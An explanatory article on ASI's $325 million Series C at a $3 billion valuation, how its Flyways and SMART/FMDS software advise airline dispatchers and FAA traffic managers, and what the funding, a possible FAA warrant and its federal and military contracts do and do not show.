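# ASI's $325 million funding round and its air traffic software

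## What ASI does and where its software fits in air traffic control

ASI is a Boston company that makes forecasting software for air traffic, military operations and power grids. On 20 October 2026 it announced it had raised $325 million at a $3 billion valuation, as Dina (2026) reported in *ASI hits a $3bn valuation*. Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led the round.

ASI's $3 billion valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the price investors paid per share. The October round was a Series C, by convention a startup's third lettered sale of shares to outside investors, after Series A and B. ASI's Series B raised $34 million in December 2023, according to WilmerHale (2023), the law firm that advised it.

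ASI stands for Air Space Intelligence, the company's former name, and has nothing to do with artificial superintelligence, which has the same abbreviation. Another company called ASI, in Utah, raised money a month before this funding round. SoftBank invested $225 million in that company and formed a joint venture to build autonomous equipment for roads, airports and railways, as Dina (2026) reported in *SoftBank invests $225M in ASI and forms autonomous construction venture*.

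In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs US air traffic control and regulates aviation safety, chose ASI, a Boston company, to build new planning software for the national airspace. ASI's software is for traffic flow management and for the route planning that airlines do themselves. Traffic flow management means matching the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle, hours or days ahead. The people who do it work with forecasts and counts of flights, and they talk to airlines and other FAA facilities. Keeping aircraft a safe distance apart minute by minute, which is called separation, is a different job. Controllers do it by watching particular aircraft and talking to their pilots.

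### One flight on a stormy day

A hypothetical flight from Seattle to Boston is scheduled to leave at noon Eastern time and land at five. Forecasters expect thunderstorms around Boston in the late afternoon.

An airline employee called a dispatcher plans each flight's route. Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool* describes how dispatchers at Alaska Airlines do this without ASI's help. A couple of hours before departure, the dispatcher reviews the weather forecasts and airspace constraints, picks one of several standard routes between the two cities and files it. A long-standing federal rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight. The dispatcher must also follow its progress, and cancel or replan it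 if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely. Kwon, in *Aerospace America*, found that an Alaska dispatcher typically had about 20 flights to route and gathered the information for each by hand from several websites.

Dispatchers use Flyways, ASI's route-planning software for airlines, at this desk. According to Alaska Business, it scans all scheduled and active flights across the country and predicts how weather and traffic will affect them. When it finds a better route, it alerts the dispatcher. In Kwon's example, a slight change of path would catch a more favorable wind and cut seven minutes from the flight. For the Boston flight, it might suggest a track well south of the storms.

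The dispatcher can refuse a recommended route and often has reason to. Pasha Saleh, then Alaska's head of corporate development, gave Fortune (2021) two reasons. The software may send an aircraft straight toward a storm that it forecasts will be gone by the time the aircraft arrives, and a cautious dispatcher may not want to rely on that forecast. The FAA also prefers certain routes and may turn down an alternative even if it is more efficient. After a refusal, Flyways asks the dispatcher for the reason, and the answers are used to improve the model. After an acceptance, the dispatcher copies the route into a separate flight-planning system that already has FAA approval. Saleh told Skift (2021) that this arrangement meant the airline didn't need a new regulatory approval, since dispatchers could do their jobs even if the recommendations stopped.

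The planning described so far covers one airline's flight. The Command Center, the FAA facility in Warrenton, Virginia, that manages traffic flow for the whole country, determines whether Boston can take everybody's flights at five o'clock. The FAA coordinates up to 50,000 flights a day, with about 5,000 aircraft in the air at the busiest times, according to its *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)*. Klapper (2022), who visited the center, noted that nobody there talks to pilots. The staff compare demand, meaning the flights that want to use an airport or stretch of airspace in a given period, with capacity, the number it can safely take. Storms don't change demand, but they cut capacity because aircraft need wider spacing in poor visibility and a large storm closes some routes.

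An advance planning team at the Command Center looks at the next day's weather and works out what limits it may require. On the day, the staff hold a conference call with the major FAA facilities and the airlines every two hours from 7:15 a.m. to 9:15 p.m. Much of the argument is about how far to slow the traffic, which the staff call the rate. "The rates are always the contention," Chris Citrola, a national traffic management officer, told Klapper. A rate that is too low keeps passengers at the gate unnecessarily, while one that is too high sends more aircraft toward Boston than can land there.

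The staff prefer the mildest measure that will work. They can slow flights already in the air or send them around the weather, which may make passengers a few minutes late. If that is not enough, they start a ground delay program. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, each flight bound for the affected airport gets an arrival slot, and its departure time is that slot minus the estimated flying time. Suppose the Seattle flight takes five hours and gets a slot at 6:10 instead of 5:00. It now leaves at 1:10 instead of noon. Its passengers wait 70 minutes on the ground in Seattle, which burns far less fuel than circling near Boston. An airspace flow program applies the same method to congested airspace, such as when a line of storms lies across the usual routes into the Northeast.

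The most restrictive tool is the ground stop, an FAA order that keeps flights from departing. It overrides every other measure and usually comes with little or no warning. Flights get no new departure time until the FAA lifts it. In its guidance, the FAA therefore tells staff to look for alternatives first.

The FAA is buying ASI's other two products for this stage of the process. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) is the data and planning system that ASI is building for the Command Center. It combines flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate current and upcoming traffic and where capacity will run short. Managers will use it to adjust schedules and routes, according to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the contract. Weather, airport capacity and other data are now in separate systems, and staff often work across many screens and spreadsheets.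 *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, has complained that none of the agency's facilities has a single picture of the entire national airspace.

Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) is the part of FMDS that predicts congestion and recommends schedule and route changes. It is meant to act earlier than a ground delay program. On the morning of the Boston storm, or the day before, SMART might flag that too many flights are due between five and six o'clock and propose that some leave a little earlier or later, or take another route. If the airlines and the FAA agree, the ground delay program can be smaller or may be unnecessary. Officials hope eventually to predict conditions up to six months ahead, according to Flying's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.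 Predictions that far ahead must rely mostly on airline schedules and seasonal patterns, since nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm months in advance. The first deployment concentrated on airspace at 24,000 feet and above, and since November 2026 the system has covered all 22 en route centers, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

En route centers control aircraft between airports. They and the airport towers apply the Command Center's limits. The Seattle tower holds the flight until its assigned time. Along the way, an en route center may have to keep a set number of miles between successive aircraft on the same path so that they reach Boston at a rate the airport can handle.

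Once the flight is moving, controllers are responsible for keeping it from colliding with other aircraft. A tower controller clears it for takeoff, controllers at a series of en route centers watch it across the country, approach controllers line it up for Boston, and the tower there clears it to land. If a storm cell grows across its path and the captain asks to turn left, a controller checks for other aircraft there and answers within seconds, with no involvement from Flyways or SMART.

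### Advice and control

Much of the language around ASI suggests otherwise. The web title of Dina's report on the funding describes "AI that runs air traffic." ASI's *Company* page says it is building "the intelligence that runs the physical world," and its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, referred in the funding announcement to AI systems that can "manage and control physical assets." The headline of the FAA's June announcement also called the product air traffic control software.

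The FAA is more careful in its technical fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, where it presents the system as a "planning layer" alongside existing FAA systems and leaves controllers responsible for separation. Ryan (2026) wrote in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that SMART does not control aircraft and that FAA personnel must review its recommendations. "Runs" is therefore the wrong verb, because the software advises the people who manage traffic flow and gives no instructions to pilots.

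Such advice still affects flights and controllers. When a traffic manager orders a ground delay based on a forecast, flights have to wait, needlessly if the forecast overstates the storm. If it understates the storm, too many aircraft converge on the same airspace, and controllers have to slow them, turn them or put them into holding patterns. Keeping aircraft separated is a second line of defense against a bad plan, but a bad plan makes that work harder. A fair test of SMART would measure both kinds of error, and controllers' workload as well as the minutes passengers save.

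The FAA's use of the software also differs from an airline's. Flyways helps one company choose routes for its own aircraft, and a suggestion is useful if it saves that company fuel. SMART has to deal with flights from competing airlines. Moving one airline's departure by ten minutes may free a slot for another's, and FAA guidance requires ground delay programs to spread delay equitably among users. An airline can therefore have good reason to resist a recommendation that is efficient for the system as a whole.

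The FAA would also depend on the software more than an airline does. An Alaska dispatcher can ignore Flyways, or lose it for an afternoon, and go back to the older way of working. FMDS is supposed to become what the FAA calls the "technological backbone" of the Command Center, and a national facility could not manage as easily without its main source of data. Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, told Kwon that AI for airline route planning probably draws less scrutiny from regulators than AI in an aircraft's own electronics would, partly because the FAA reviews the routes anyway. That review is less reassuring when the FAA is the customer, because the agency is then reviewing recommendations from a system its own planners rely on.

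Experience with airlines is still some evidence. Forecasting where aircraft and storms will be is a large part of both tasks, and dispatchers have had years to find fault with ASI's forecasts. But Rose found skeptics who doubted that a tool for airline dispatchers would scale up to the whole US airspace, and their doubts are reasonable given the differences in purpose and dependence.

### From one airline to the FAA

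Phillip Buckendorf, Kris Dorosz and Lucas Kukielka founded ASI in 2018. They came from a self-driving car startup that Buckendorf had created in Palo Alto the year before, and they specialized in predicting how other vehicles would move. Kwon recounts that as more competitors entered the field, they began to ask whether shipping or aviation had similar problems. Saleh, who knew one of them, invited the three to Alaska's operations center in Seattle. They had expected something out of science fiction but found green-screen terminals, paper weather charts and software that was ten or twenty years old.

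They spent the next two years developing Flyways, much of that time on the operations floor with the dispatchers. The dispatchers' union needed reassurance that nobody was trying to replace its members. Alaska began trying the software in mid-2020 and began a multiyear license in January 2021. Delta and United followed.

ASI next expanded into the military market, and by December 2023 it was selling to the Department of Defense as well as to airlines, according to *Investing in Air Space Intelligence* (Ulevitch, 2023). Ulevitch is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and wrote the post to explain why the firm had just invested in ASI, so it is not a neutral source. Rose lists the Army and the Air Force among the customers. The FAA award of June 2026, which ASI puts at $875 million over 12 years, brought the company into the federal side of air traffic. ASI now also sells to the energy industry.

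Figures like that one need care because government contracts often have a ceiling, the most they can pay out, which is different from the money already ordered or paid. ASI's newest Army contract, for example, lets the Army order up to $99 million over five years but doesn't guarantee the company that amount, according to EconoTimes' *Air Space Intelligence Raises $325 Million at $3 Billion Valuation* (2026).

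## The funding round and the price investors paid

ASI announced its Series C four months after the FAA award and three weeks after the Army could start placing orders under its new contract. Spark Capital led the round, and the other investors included Meritech Capital, Craft Ventures, Energy Impact Partners, Andreessen Horowitz and affiliates of Citadel Securities, according to WilmerHale's *Air Space Intelligence Secures $325M Series C at $3B Valuation* (2026). Citadel Securities is a trading firm. The others specialize in private companies, and Energy Impact Partners' own backers include electric utilities.

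Two of these investors already owned part of ASI. Andreessen Horowitz led the 2023 round and Spark took part in it, according to WilmerHale. A lead investor normally negotiates the price, so the $3 billion figure was probably negotiated between ASI and one of its own shareholders. Spark would have known the company better than a newcomer, which makes its judgment worth more, but a high price also raised the paper value of the shares it bought in 2023. The other four firms are not on WilmerHale's list of 2023 investors, so their willingness to buy is some reassurance that Spark wasn't just raising the value of its own shares.

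ASI plans to spend the money on hiring researchers and engineers in Boston and on more deployments in energy, logistics and "tactical edge environments," EconoTimes reports. These environments are usually military sites near the fighting, where links to central computers may be poor. The Army's first order is for "fires deconfliction," or keeping artillery and missiles out of the way of friendly aircraft. That is fairly similar to ASI's existing work with airliners, but running a power grid is much less similar.

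Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive, argues that one company should do all of this. In the announcement that Dina quotes, he said the rest of the industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars teaching AI to "manipulate words and generate text," while ASI works on physical assets. ASI argues at greater length on its website that the most important decisions happen in transportation networks, energy grids and military operations, where information arrives from radars, satellites and human reports and much of it is unreliable. According to ASI, software that turns those signals into a running model can predict what each possible decision would lead to and compare the results, so the same approach could serve an airline, a utility or an army.

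If that is right, ASI has a far larger market than aviation, and investors have a reason to pay more than they would for an aviation contractor. But it is doubtful how much carries over from one industry to the next. ASI spent years improving Flyways, partly by asking dispatchers why they had refused a route. Grid operators have different equipment, rules and emergencies, so ASI would have to gather much of that experience again. Bipsiq's *ASI Raises $325 Million in Series C Led by Spark Capital* (2026) lists the utility National Grid as a customer, but the listing doesn't show how much the utility uses the software or pays for it.

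WilmerHale's notice and the reports by EconoTimes and Bipsiq do not include ASI's revenue or profit. As a private company, ASI does not have to publish accounts. Outsiders can judge the price only from the previous round, the size of the government contracts and the prices of similar companies.

### From $300 million to $3 billion

The December 2023 round valued ASI at roughly $300 million. Air Freight News' *AI startup for aerospace valued at about $300 million* attributed that valuation to unnamed people familiar with the deal, so it is less certain than the 2026 figure, which ASI announced itself. Capital Brief's *Andreesen Horowitz leads funding round for AI airspace startup* reported that the 2023 round came together in less than three weeks.

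| | December 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $34 million | $325 million |
| Valuation | About $300 million | $3 billion |
| Lead investor | Andreessen Horowitz | Spark Capital |
| Main business | Flyways for airlines | Air traffic, military and energy software |
| Government contracts | Two Air Force contracts totaling $2.7 million | FAA, $875 million over 12 years; Army, up to $99 million over five |

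The valuation rose tenfold in less than three years, more than doubling each year on average. The share price rose somewhat less, because the valuation also includes new shares that ASI issued along the way. A share bought in 2023 was worth between eight and ten times as much in October 2026, depending on whether each reported valuation includes the money raised. The $34 million that investors put in during 2023 would therefore have become about $270 million to $340 million on paper. Any shares that ASI gave its employees between the rounds would lower those numbers.

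ASI's government business changed the most. In 2023 the military market was mainly a hope. Andreessen Horowitz, which had followed ASI since its Series A, said it invested partly because tools built for airlines could also benefit the Department of Defense. By October 2026 ASI had the Army contract and had beaten two much larger companies, Palantir and Thales, to the FAA contract. The FAA had started using the software in September.

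Investors also became more interested in this kind of AI. In March 2026, AI researcher Yann LeCun's startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion to build technology that handles the real world better than chatbots do. It was less than three months old and was valued at $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). If a company that young can command more than ASI, some of ASI's tenfold rise may come from the market for AI companies rather than anything ASI did. Outsiders cannot separate the two without ASI's revenue figures for both years.

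### What share the investors bought

WilmerHale's notice doesn't specify whether the $3 billion valuation is post-money, which includes the new investment, or pre-money, which excludes it.

If the $3 billion valuation is post-money, it includes the investors' $325 million. ASI was then worth $2.675 billion before the round, and the investors bought 325 ÷ 3,000, or about 10.8 percent of the company. If the valuation is pre-money, ASI was worth $3 billion before the round and $3.325 billion afterward, and the investors bought 325 ÷ 3,325, or about 9.8 percent.

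Whether the valuation includes the money raised changes the ASI investors' share by only one percentage point, but the difference grows with the size of the round. Bloomberg Government states that the $3.5 billion valuation of LeCun's company excludes the money raised, so its investors got about 23 percent. If the valuation had included that money, their share would have been 29 percent.

Both of ASI's percentages also assume that the whole $325 million bought shares, but headline totals sometimes include loans. The missile maker Castelion's $1 billion Series C, announced in August 2026, consisted of $800 million for shares and a $250 million credit line, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Castelion’s $1 Billion Series C Is $800 Million of Equity* (2026). At Castelion's $13 billion valuation, $800 million buys about 6 percent of the company, while $1 billion would have bought nearly 8 percent.

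### The price against the contracts

ASI would receive about $73 million a year from the FAA if the agency paid the full 12-year sum reported by Pope (2026) in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* in equal yearly installments. It would receive about $20 million a year from the Army if the Army ordered up to its five-year ceiling, also in equal yearly installments. The total would be about $93 million a year, and $3 billion is about 32 times that amount.

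That multiple may be too low, because the Army may order far less than its ceiling and the FAA may not spend the full $875 million. Including ASI's revenue from airlines, the Air Force and National Grid would lower it. If the valuation is post-money, the price also includes the $325 million in new cash. Without that cash, the business cost about 29 times the yearly contract figure.

The full amounts of the two contracts add up to $974 million, just under a third of the $3 billion valuation. Much of that money would arrive years from now, and a dollar in 2037 is worth less than a dollar today. At an illustrative discount rate of 10 percent a year, the payments are worth about $570 million now, or 19 percent of the valuation. ASI would also have to pay its engineers and computing bills out of that sum. So at least four-fifths of the valuation depends on other customers, renewals and products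 that ASI has yet to sell.

The investors need still more growth to profit on their shares. If they hope to triple their money, ASI would have to be worth $9 billion. If buyers by then pay eight times yearly revenue for a mature software company, ASI would need to take in about $1.1 billion a year, roughly 12 times what the two contracts could pay in an average year. Both assumptions are hypothetical, and a faster-growing company would sell for a higher multiple. But under any reasonable assumptions, revenue from the FAA and the Army alone can't justify the price.

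Investors valued Shield AI, which makes military drones and the software that flies them, at $12.7 billion in 2026, when it projected revenue above $540 million for the year. That valuation was at most about 23.5 times projected revenue. To match that ratio, ASI would need about $128 million in annual revenue, which is $35 million more than the two contracts would pay at their maximum. Airlines, the Air Force and National Grid might well supply the difference, so ASI's price isn't obviously high relative to Shield AI's.

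The comparison is rough, though. Shield AI's figure is a forecast of one year's sales to all its customers, while ASI's is an average of the most that two customers could pay over several years. Shield AI also sells aircraft, which cost money to build, and investors usually pay less for a dollar of hardware sales than for a dollar of software sales. Both prices come from private rounds at a time of great enthusiasm for AI and defense companies, so if investors overpaid for one, they could easily have overpaid for the other.

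### The FAA's possible stake

Politico reported in October 2026 that the FAA plans to obtain a right to buy ASI shares at a set price. Such a right is usually called a warrant. Its holder gains if the shares become worth more than the set price and can leave it unused if they don't. The reported terms are preliminary and expire at the end of 2026, so the FAA and ASI would have to complete the deal by then, extend the terms or start again.

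The best-known precedent is the US government's August 2025 agreement to buy about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 a share. The government paid with $8.9 billion it had already committed to Intel, mostly in grants. It also got a five-year warrant for another 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By the end of 2025 Intel's shares were trading above $35.

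The main argument for a public stake in ASI is that taxpayers could make a similar gain. The FAA's contract almost certainly helped to raise the company's price, and without a public stake all of that increase goes to private shareholders. The public is also taking a risk on fairly new software in a system it depends on. A warrant would give taxpayers a share of the gain if the software succeeds, and they would lose nothing on the warrant itself if the software fails.

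How much they would gain depends on how the set price compares with the October price. The table below shows the government's profit from a hypothetical right to buy 5 percent of ASI, if it used the right when ASI was worth the amount at the top of each column. The 5 percent and both set prices are invented for the example and are not the reported terms.

| Set price, as a value for the whole company | ASI worth $1.5 billion | ASI worth $3 billion | ASI worth $6 billion |
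|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million, the 2023 level | $60 million | $135 million | $285 million |
| $3 billion, the October 2026 level | $0 | $0 | $150 million |

At the 2023 price, the government would pay $15 million for shares that the October investors valued at $150 million. It would immediately gain $135 million at the expense of ASI's other shareholders, an amount equal to about 15 percent of the FAA contract. At the October price, it would profit only from later growth.

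Even then, the right would be worth something on the day the government got it. Suppose ASI has a one-in-three chance of reaching $6 billion and a two-in-three chance of falling to $1.5 billion. Those outcomes average $3 billion, so the October price would be fair. The right would pay $150 million in the good case and nothing in the bad one, which averages $50 million. This calculation leaves out any shares ASI issues later, which would shrink the government's portion.

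The main argument against the plan is the conflict of interest. The FAA is already ASI's customer and the regulator of aviation safety, and the warrant could make it a part owner as well. In the example, once ASI is worth more than the set price, every further $1 billion in its value adds $50 million to the government's profit. The FAA can affect that value by deciding how much software to order, whether to pause the system after a fault and what to publish about the results. Its safety staff and its traffic managers work in different offices, but they answer to the same administrator. Companies competing with ASI for the FAA's next contract would also have reason to wonder whether they would be treated fairly.

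The Intel deal doesn't settle this problem, because the government isn't responsible for deciding whether Intel's chips are safe. FAA officials wouldn't keep any profit from the warrant, so their incentive is weaker than a private owner's. But an agency that has announced a stake in a company will be embarrassed if the company's product fails, and that may make it slow to admit a fault. Giving the warrant to another department, such as the Treasury, would reduce the conflict without removing it, since the same administration would still hold the warrant and judge whether the software is safe. The FAA could also have pushed for a lower contract price, which would have saved taxpayers money without giving the agency any interest in ASI's share price.

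### What a private price can show

The October round is good evidence that ASI can pay its bills for some time. The $325 million equals about three and a half years of average revenue from the FAA and Army contracts, assuming both pay their maximum. The FAA would be in trouble if the supplier of its main planning system ran out of money. The round is also evidence that several professional investors, who could ask for revenue figures and contracts that the public can't see, thought the shares were worth buying.

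The $3 billion figure is weaker evidence of what the whole company is worth. Investors bought about a tenth of ASI, and the valuation is calculated as if every other share were worth the same as theirs. Other shares are usually worth less, because venture investors tend to buy preferred shares, which commonly let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If ASI sold its new shares on those terms at a post-money valuation of $3 billion, and a buyer later took over the company for $1 billion, the October investors could recover their full $325 million. An ordinary 10.8 percent holding would bring only about $108 million. Investors will pay more for shares with that protection, which inflates the valuation of the whole company.

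Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used legal filings to estimate the value of each class of share at 135 private American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. On average, the reported valuation was 48 percent above their estimate of fair value, and nearly half of the companies fell below $1 billion after the correction. If ASI's reported valuation were also 48 percent too high, the company would be worth about $2 billion. Its actual value could be higher or lower, depending on the terms its investors got.

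A private company's price also lacks the daily correction of a stock market. HedgeCo.Net made this point about Castelion, calling its $13 billion valuation "not a public-market print." People who think a listed company is overpriced can sell its shares or bet against them, but those who think ASI is overpriced can only decline to invest, so the price is set by the investors who agree to it.

The funding round adds very little evidence about how well the software works. The FAA had been using it for only a few weeks when ASI announced the deal, so the investors can't have seen how it performed over a winter or a summer storm season. They had good reason to value ASI's contracts, which bring in money whether or not flights run closer to schedule. Because those contracts helped produce the $3 billion valuation, the valuation isn't separate evidence that the FAA chose well.

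## The contracts behind the valuation and the record of earlier FAA software

ASI's FAA contract could pay it up to $875.95 million between 23 June 2026 and 21 June 2038. The FAA committed $11.5 million of that, or 1.3 percent, at signing, according to HigherGov (2026), which republishes federal contract records. The rest depends on later FAA decisions, and the agency has a long history of buying air traffic software that arrived late and did less than officials had promised.

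### What the FAA ordered

FMDS will replace the Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS), the software that traffic managers have long used to plan ground delay programs and reroutes. The FAA listed the old system's faults in a presentation for airlines and other users, *Flow Management Data & Services (FMDS) Program Overview* (2022). Staff had to work with 13 desktop applications and 44 web applications, some of which duplicated each other, and combine the information by hand. The main computers, in Atlantic City, struggled at peak load. The backup site in Oklahoma City had fewer functions and was a "cold spare," which staff would have to start up before anyone could use it.

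The FAA planned to run FMDS from two complete sites, one on each coast, that would share the load and could immediately take over from each other. One main application and six supporting ones would replace the 57. On its current web page, *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, the FAA still promises immediate switching to a backup and a single integrated display.

Engineers can easily check these requirements by shutting down one site during a drill and timing how long the other takes to pick up the work. The requirements have little to do with AI. Much of the contract is an ordinary replacement of an aging computer system, and FMDS could succeed at that even if SMART's forecasts were no better than the ones traffic managers make today.

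The changeover is also risky because the Command Center can't close while ASI replaces its software. An earlier FAA planning order, which G2Xchange lists, divided the work into three steps. The first dealt with equipment at remote sites, and the second was to retire the TFMS core. The FAA has to keep the old system running until that second step is finished.

SMART's requirements are vaguer, starting with how far ahead it must predict. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Palantir, Thales, and a startup are competing* (2026) described a tool that would extend predictions from 15 minutes to two hours. When the FAA announced the award, Pawlyk (2026), in *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization*, wrote of hours or even days, while FLYING reported that officials hoped for six months. A claim that SMART "predicts congestion" therefore means little unless it specifies how far ahead,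 since the software could be very good at two-hour forecasts but useless at six-month ones.

Bloomberg's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* also made it sound as if SMART would handle separation. Its example was two flights that might converge, for which the software would suggest a route change. But the "conflicts" in the FAA's announcement are mostly scheduling clashes, such as too many flights due at one airport in the same hour.

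The promised benefits are also inexact. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in the FAA announcement that the software would end up "slashing thousands of delays and cancellations," but he didn't specify a period or a baseline. If one flight in ten ran late on a day with 50,000 flights, there would be 5,000 delays that day, so a promise to remove "thousands" would be very easy to meet.

The dates are firmer. An FAA official told reporters that SMART would begin "operational validation" in the fall of 2026 and reach full implementation by the end of 2028, according to Guisbond in The Air Current, an aviation news service. The contract runs for more than nine years after that, so a large part of the ceiling is probably for running and updating the software rather than building it.

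### How ASI won

The FAA surveyed possible suppliers of a replacement for TFMS in November 2020 and June 2022, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring it to modernize the system. On 24 September 2025 the agency opened what it called a vendor challenge (FAA, 2025). In such a purchase, an agency describes a problem and asks companies to propose solutions, instead of first writing a detailed specification for them to price.

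Companies had until 10 October to respond, according to SAM Daily's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* (2025). AIN's *FAA Challenge Seeks ATC Flow Control Program Development* (2025) explained that the FAA wanted a faster way of buying. A 16-day window also helps a company that already has a working product. ASI could show software that airline dispatchers used every day, while a rival starting from scratch would have had little to demonstrate.

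By April 2026 the FAA had brought in Palantir, Thales and ASI to compete on the AI tool, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Palantir, Thales Among Companies Competing on FAA AI Tool* (2026). HigherGov's record of the contract lists 12 bids. Most likely, 12 companies answered the FMDS challenge and the FAA narrowed them to three, although its award announcement doesn't describe the stages. The record puts the contract in a category for open competitions held after the agency has excluded some suppliers.

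The losing bidders were Thales, one of the world's best-known makers of air traffic systems, and Palantir, a major software supplier to the US government. Pawlyk notes that Palantir is working on a separate FAA project that uses AI to reduce close calls on runways, so the agency was willing to buy from it. The FAA weighed quality against price, which allowed it to pay more for a proposal it thought better. Its announcement doesn't include the scores or the losing prices, so outsiders can't tell whether ASI had the best software, the lowest price or some of both.

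ASI's political action committee gave $2,500 to the congressional campaign of Duffy's son-in-law in March 2026, while the FAA was still choosing. *A Small AI Startup, $1 Billion in Federal Deals* (No Hate Hot Takes, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter critical of the company, reports the donation but acknowledges that no evidence connects it to the award. The sum is also tiny compared with the contract. Published scores would be better evidence on this question than either side's assurances.

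A more practical concern is that the FAA gave one company both systems in 2026. In its 2022 presentation, the agency planned to buy the TFMS replacement and the later improvements as two investments, and it proposed using several vendors to supply independent services. It listed reliance on a single vendor among the old system's faults because that "drives up cost, and limits innovation and competition." HigherGov's record indicates that the FAA didn't require a subcontracting plan for the award.

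The FAA has good reason to use one supplier, because SMART's forecasts depend on FMDS data and two companies could blame each other when a forecast went wrong. But a 12-year contract gives ASI time to become very hard to replace. The FAA can limit this risk if it owns the data formats and the connections between the parts, so that another company could supply a better forecasting tool in, say, 2031. Outsiders can't tell from the contract record whether the FAA owns these.

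### What the FAA has agreed to pay

By early November 2026 the FAA had committed about $23.3 million, according to an analysis by the research firm Altis that No Hate Hot Takes cites. That is twice the amount at signing but only 2.7 percent of the ceiling. The FAA may order the other $853 million or so of work but does not have to.

The contract has a fixed price, so if ASI agrees to deliver software for $20 million and spends $30 million making it, ASI loses the difference. This protects taxpayers from a common kind of overrun, in which the government pays for a supplier's rising costs. It gives less protection when the FAA changes its requirements. If traffic managers find after a year that they need a different display, the FAA and ASI have to agree on a new price, and by then the FAA will have no other supplier ready to do the work.

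The FAA would also negotiate that price with limited information. It bought the system as a commercial item, a category for products also sold on the open market, and HigherGov lists the contract as exempt from federal cost accounting standards. The usual reasoning is that other buyers keep the price of a commercial product reasonable. That may be true of Flyways, which several airlines have bought, but FMDS has only one possible American customer because no other organization manages traffic flow for the whole country.

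ASI will probably have to grow quickly to do the work. HigherGov estimates that the contract would support an average of 394 full-time workers, while No Hate Hot Takes puts ASI's entire staff at roughly 165. The HigherGov estimate is rough and may be based only on the contract's value, and subcontractors could fill some of the jobs. But ASI also needs staff to serve airlines, the military and a utility. The need to hire helps to explain why ASI sought $325 million four months after the award.

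### Does the work depend on Congress?

The FAA contract is a small part of a much larger program. Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion in 2025 to modernize air traffic control, which officials call a down payment. The agency's requests for the rest have grown quickly. The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal included $4 billion for the work, and the FAA had put the need at $20 billion. On 28 September 2026 the FAA asked for $30 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA asks Congress for $30B to finish air traffic control modernization*). By 17 November the request was more than $50 billion.

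Much of the growth comes from added purchases. According to *FAA details $50B request as lawmaker pushback grows* (Wilkinson, 2026), about $10.1 billion of the November request is for new automation, cloud computing, telecommunications and traffic flow management technology. An equal amount would go to airport grants, and most of the remainder to terminals, control towers and five new en route centers. Only the technology money could pay for ASI's software. Even at its ceiling, the contract would take less than 2 percent of the $50 billion.

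The first stage of ASI's work doesn't need the new money, since Wilkinson lists the AI tool among the items the original $12.5 billion has already paid for. The full ceiling is 7 percent of that sum. Later stages are less secure because traffic flow technology is on the November list, which suggests that the FAA wants at least some new money for it. In April, Duffy had warned that vital software updates remained underfunded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist* (2026). If Congress refused the whole request, the FAA could probably still pay ASI from its regular budget, but the contract would then compete for money every year with radars and roof repairs.

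ASI has treated the program as important to its business. In April 2025, before the FAA had opened the competition, Asare (2025), then the company's head of government relations, wrote to the House transportation committee to support the bill containing the program's first funding. Asare urged "focused and substantial investment in modern, commercially proven software," the kind of software ASI was selling.

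SMART also depends on data from other FAA systems, many of which are old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Air Traffic Control* (2024) that the FAA had judged 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable. Another 54 were potentially unsustainable, according to NewsNation's *FAA has achieved 16% of air traffic upgrade goals*. Some replacements were 10 to 13 years away. A forecasting model can't make up for a radar feed that stops, so a delay elsewhere in the program could reduce what the FAA gets from ASI even if ASI delivers on time.

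### The Army, the Air Force and National Grid

ASI tells investors that one kind of software can serve airlines, armies and utilities. Its contracts outside civil aviation are the best available test of that claim, though some provide much more evidence than others.

The Air Force order is the most convincing and the least surprising. No Hate Hot Takes reports that in September 2026 the Air Force ordered $26 million of Flyways licenses for the unit at Scott Air Force Base that plans military cargo flights. ASI's earlier Air Force contracts, in 2023, totaled $2.7 million. A customer that has used a product and then buys far more of it has usually found it helpful. But the Air Force didn't invite other bids, so the order is weak evidence that ASI's software is better or cheaper than a competitor's. Planning cargo flights is also very close to what airline dispatchers do, so success there is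 little evidence that the software would work for power grids.

The Army contract of autumn 2026 is further removed from the airline business. It covers up to $99 million of planning software for military command and control, and the first order is for software to keep aircraft clear of artillery and missile fire. Part of that problem is familiar to ASI, because a shell passes through a known stretch of air for a known time, much as a storm does, and software can look for a route that avoids it.

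The Army has much less room for error than an airline. An airline crew can see a storm that Flyways misjudged and turn away, but a helicopter crew can't see a shell coming, and the safe interval may last less than a minute. The Army also has to plan with position data that is secret, out of date or jammed by an enemy. In these respects the job is closer to separation, which ASI's civilian products leave to controllers. A first order under a contract like this usually pays for adapting and testing a product, so it shows that the Army thinks the transfer is worth trying. A second order, placed after units have used the software in exercises, would be stronger evidence that it works.

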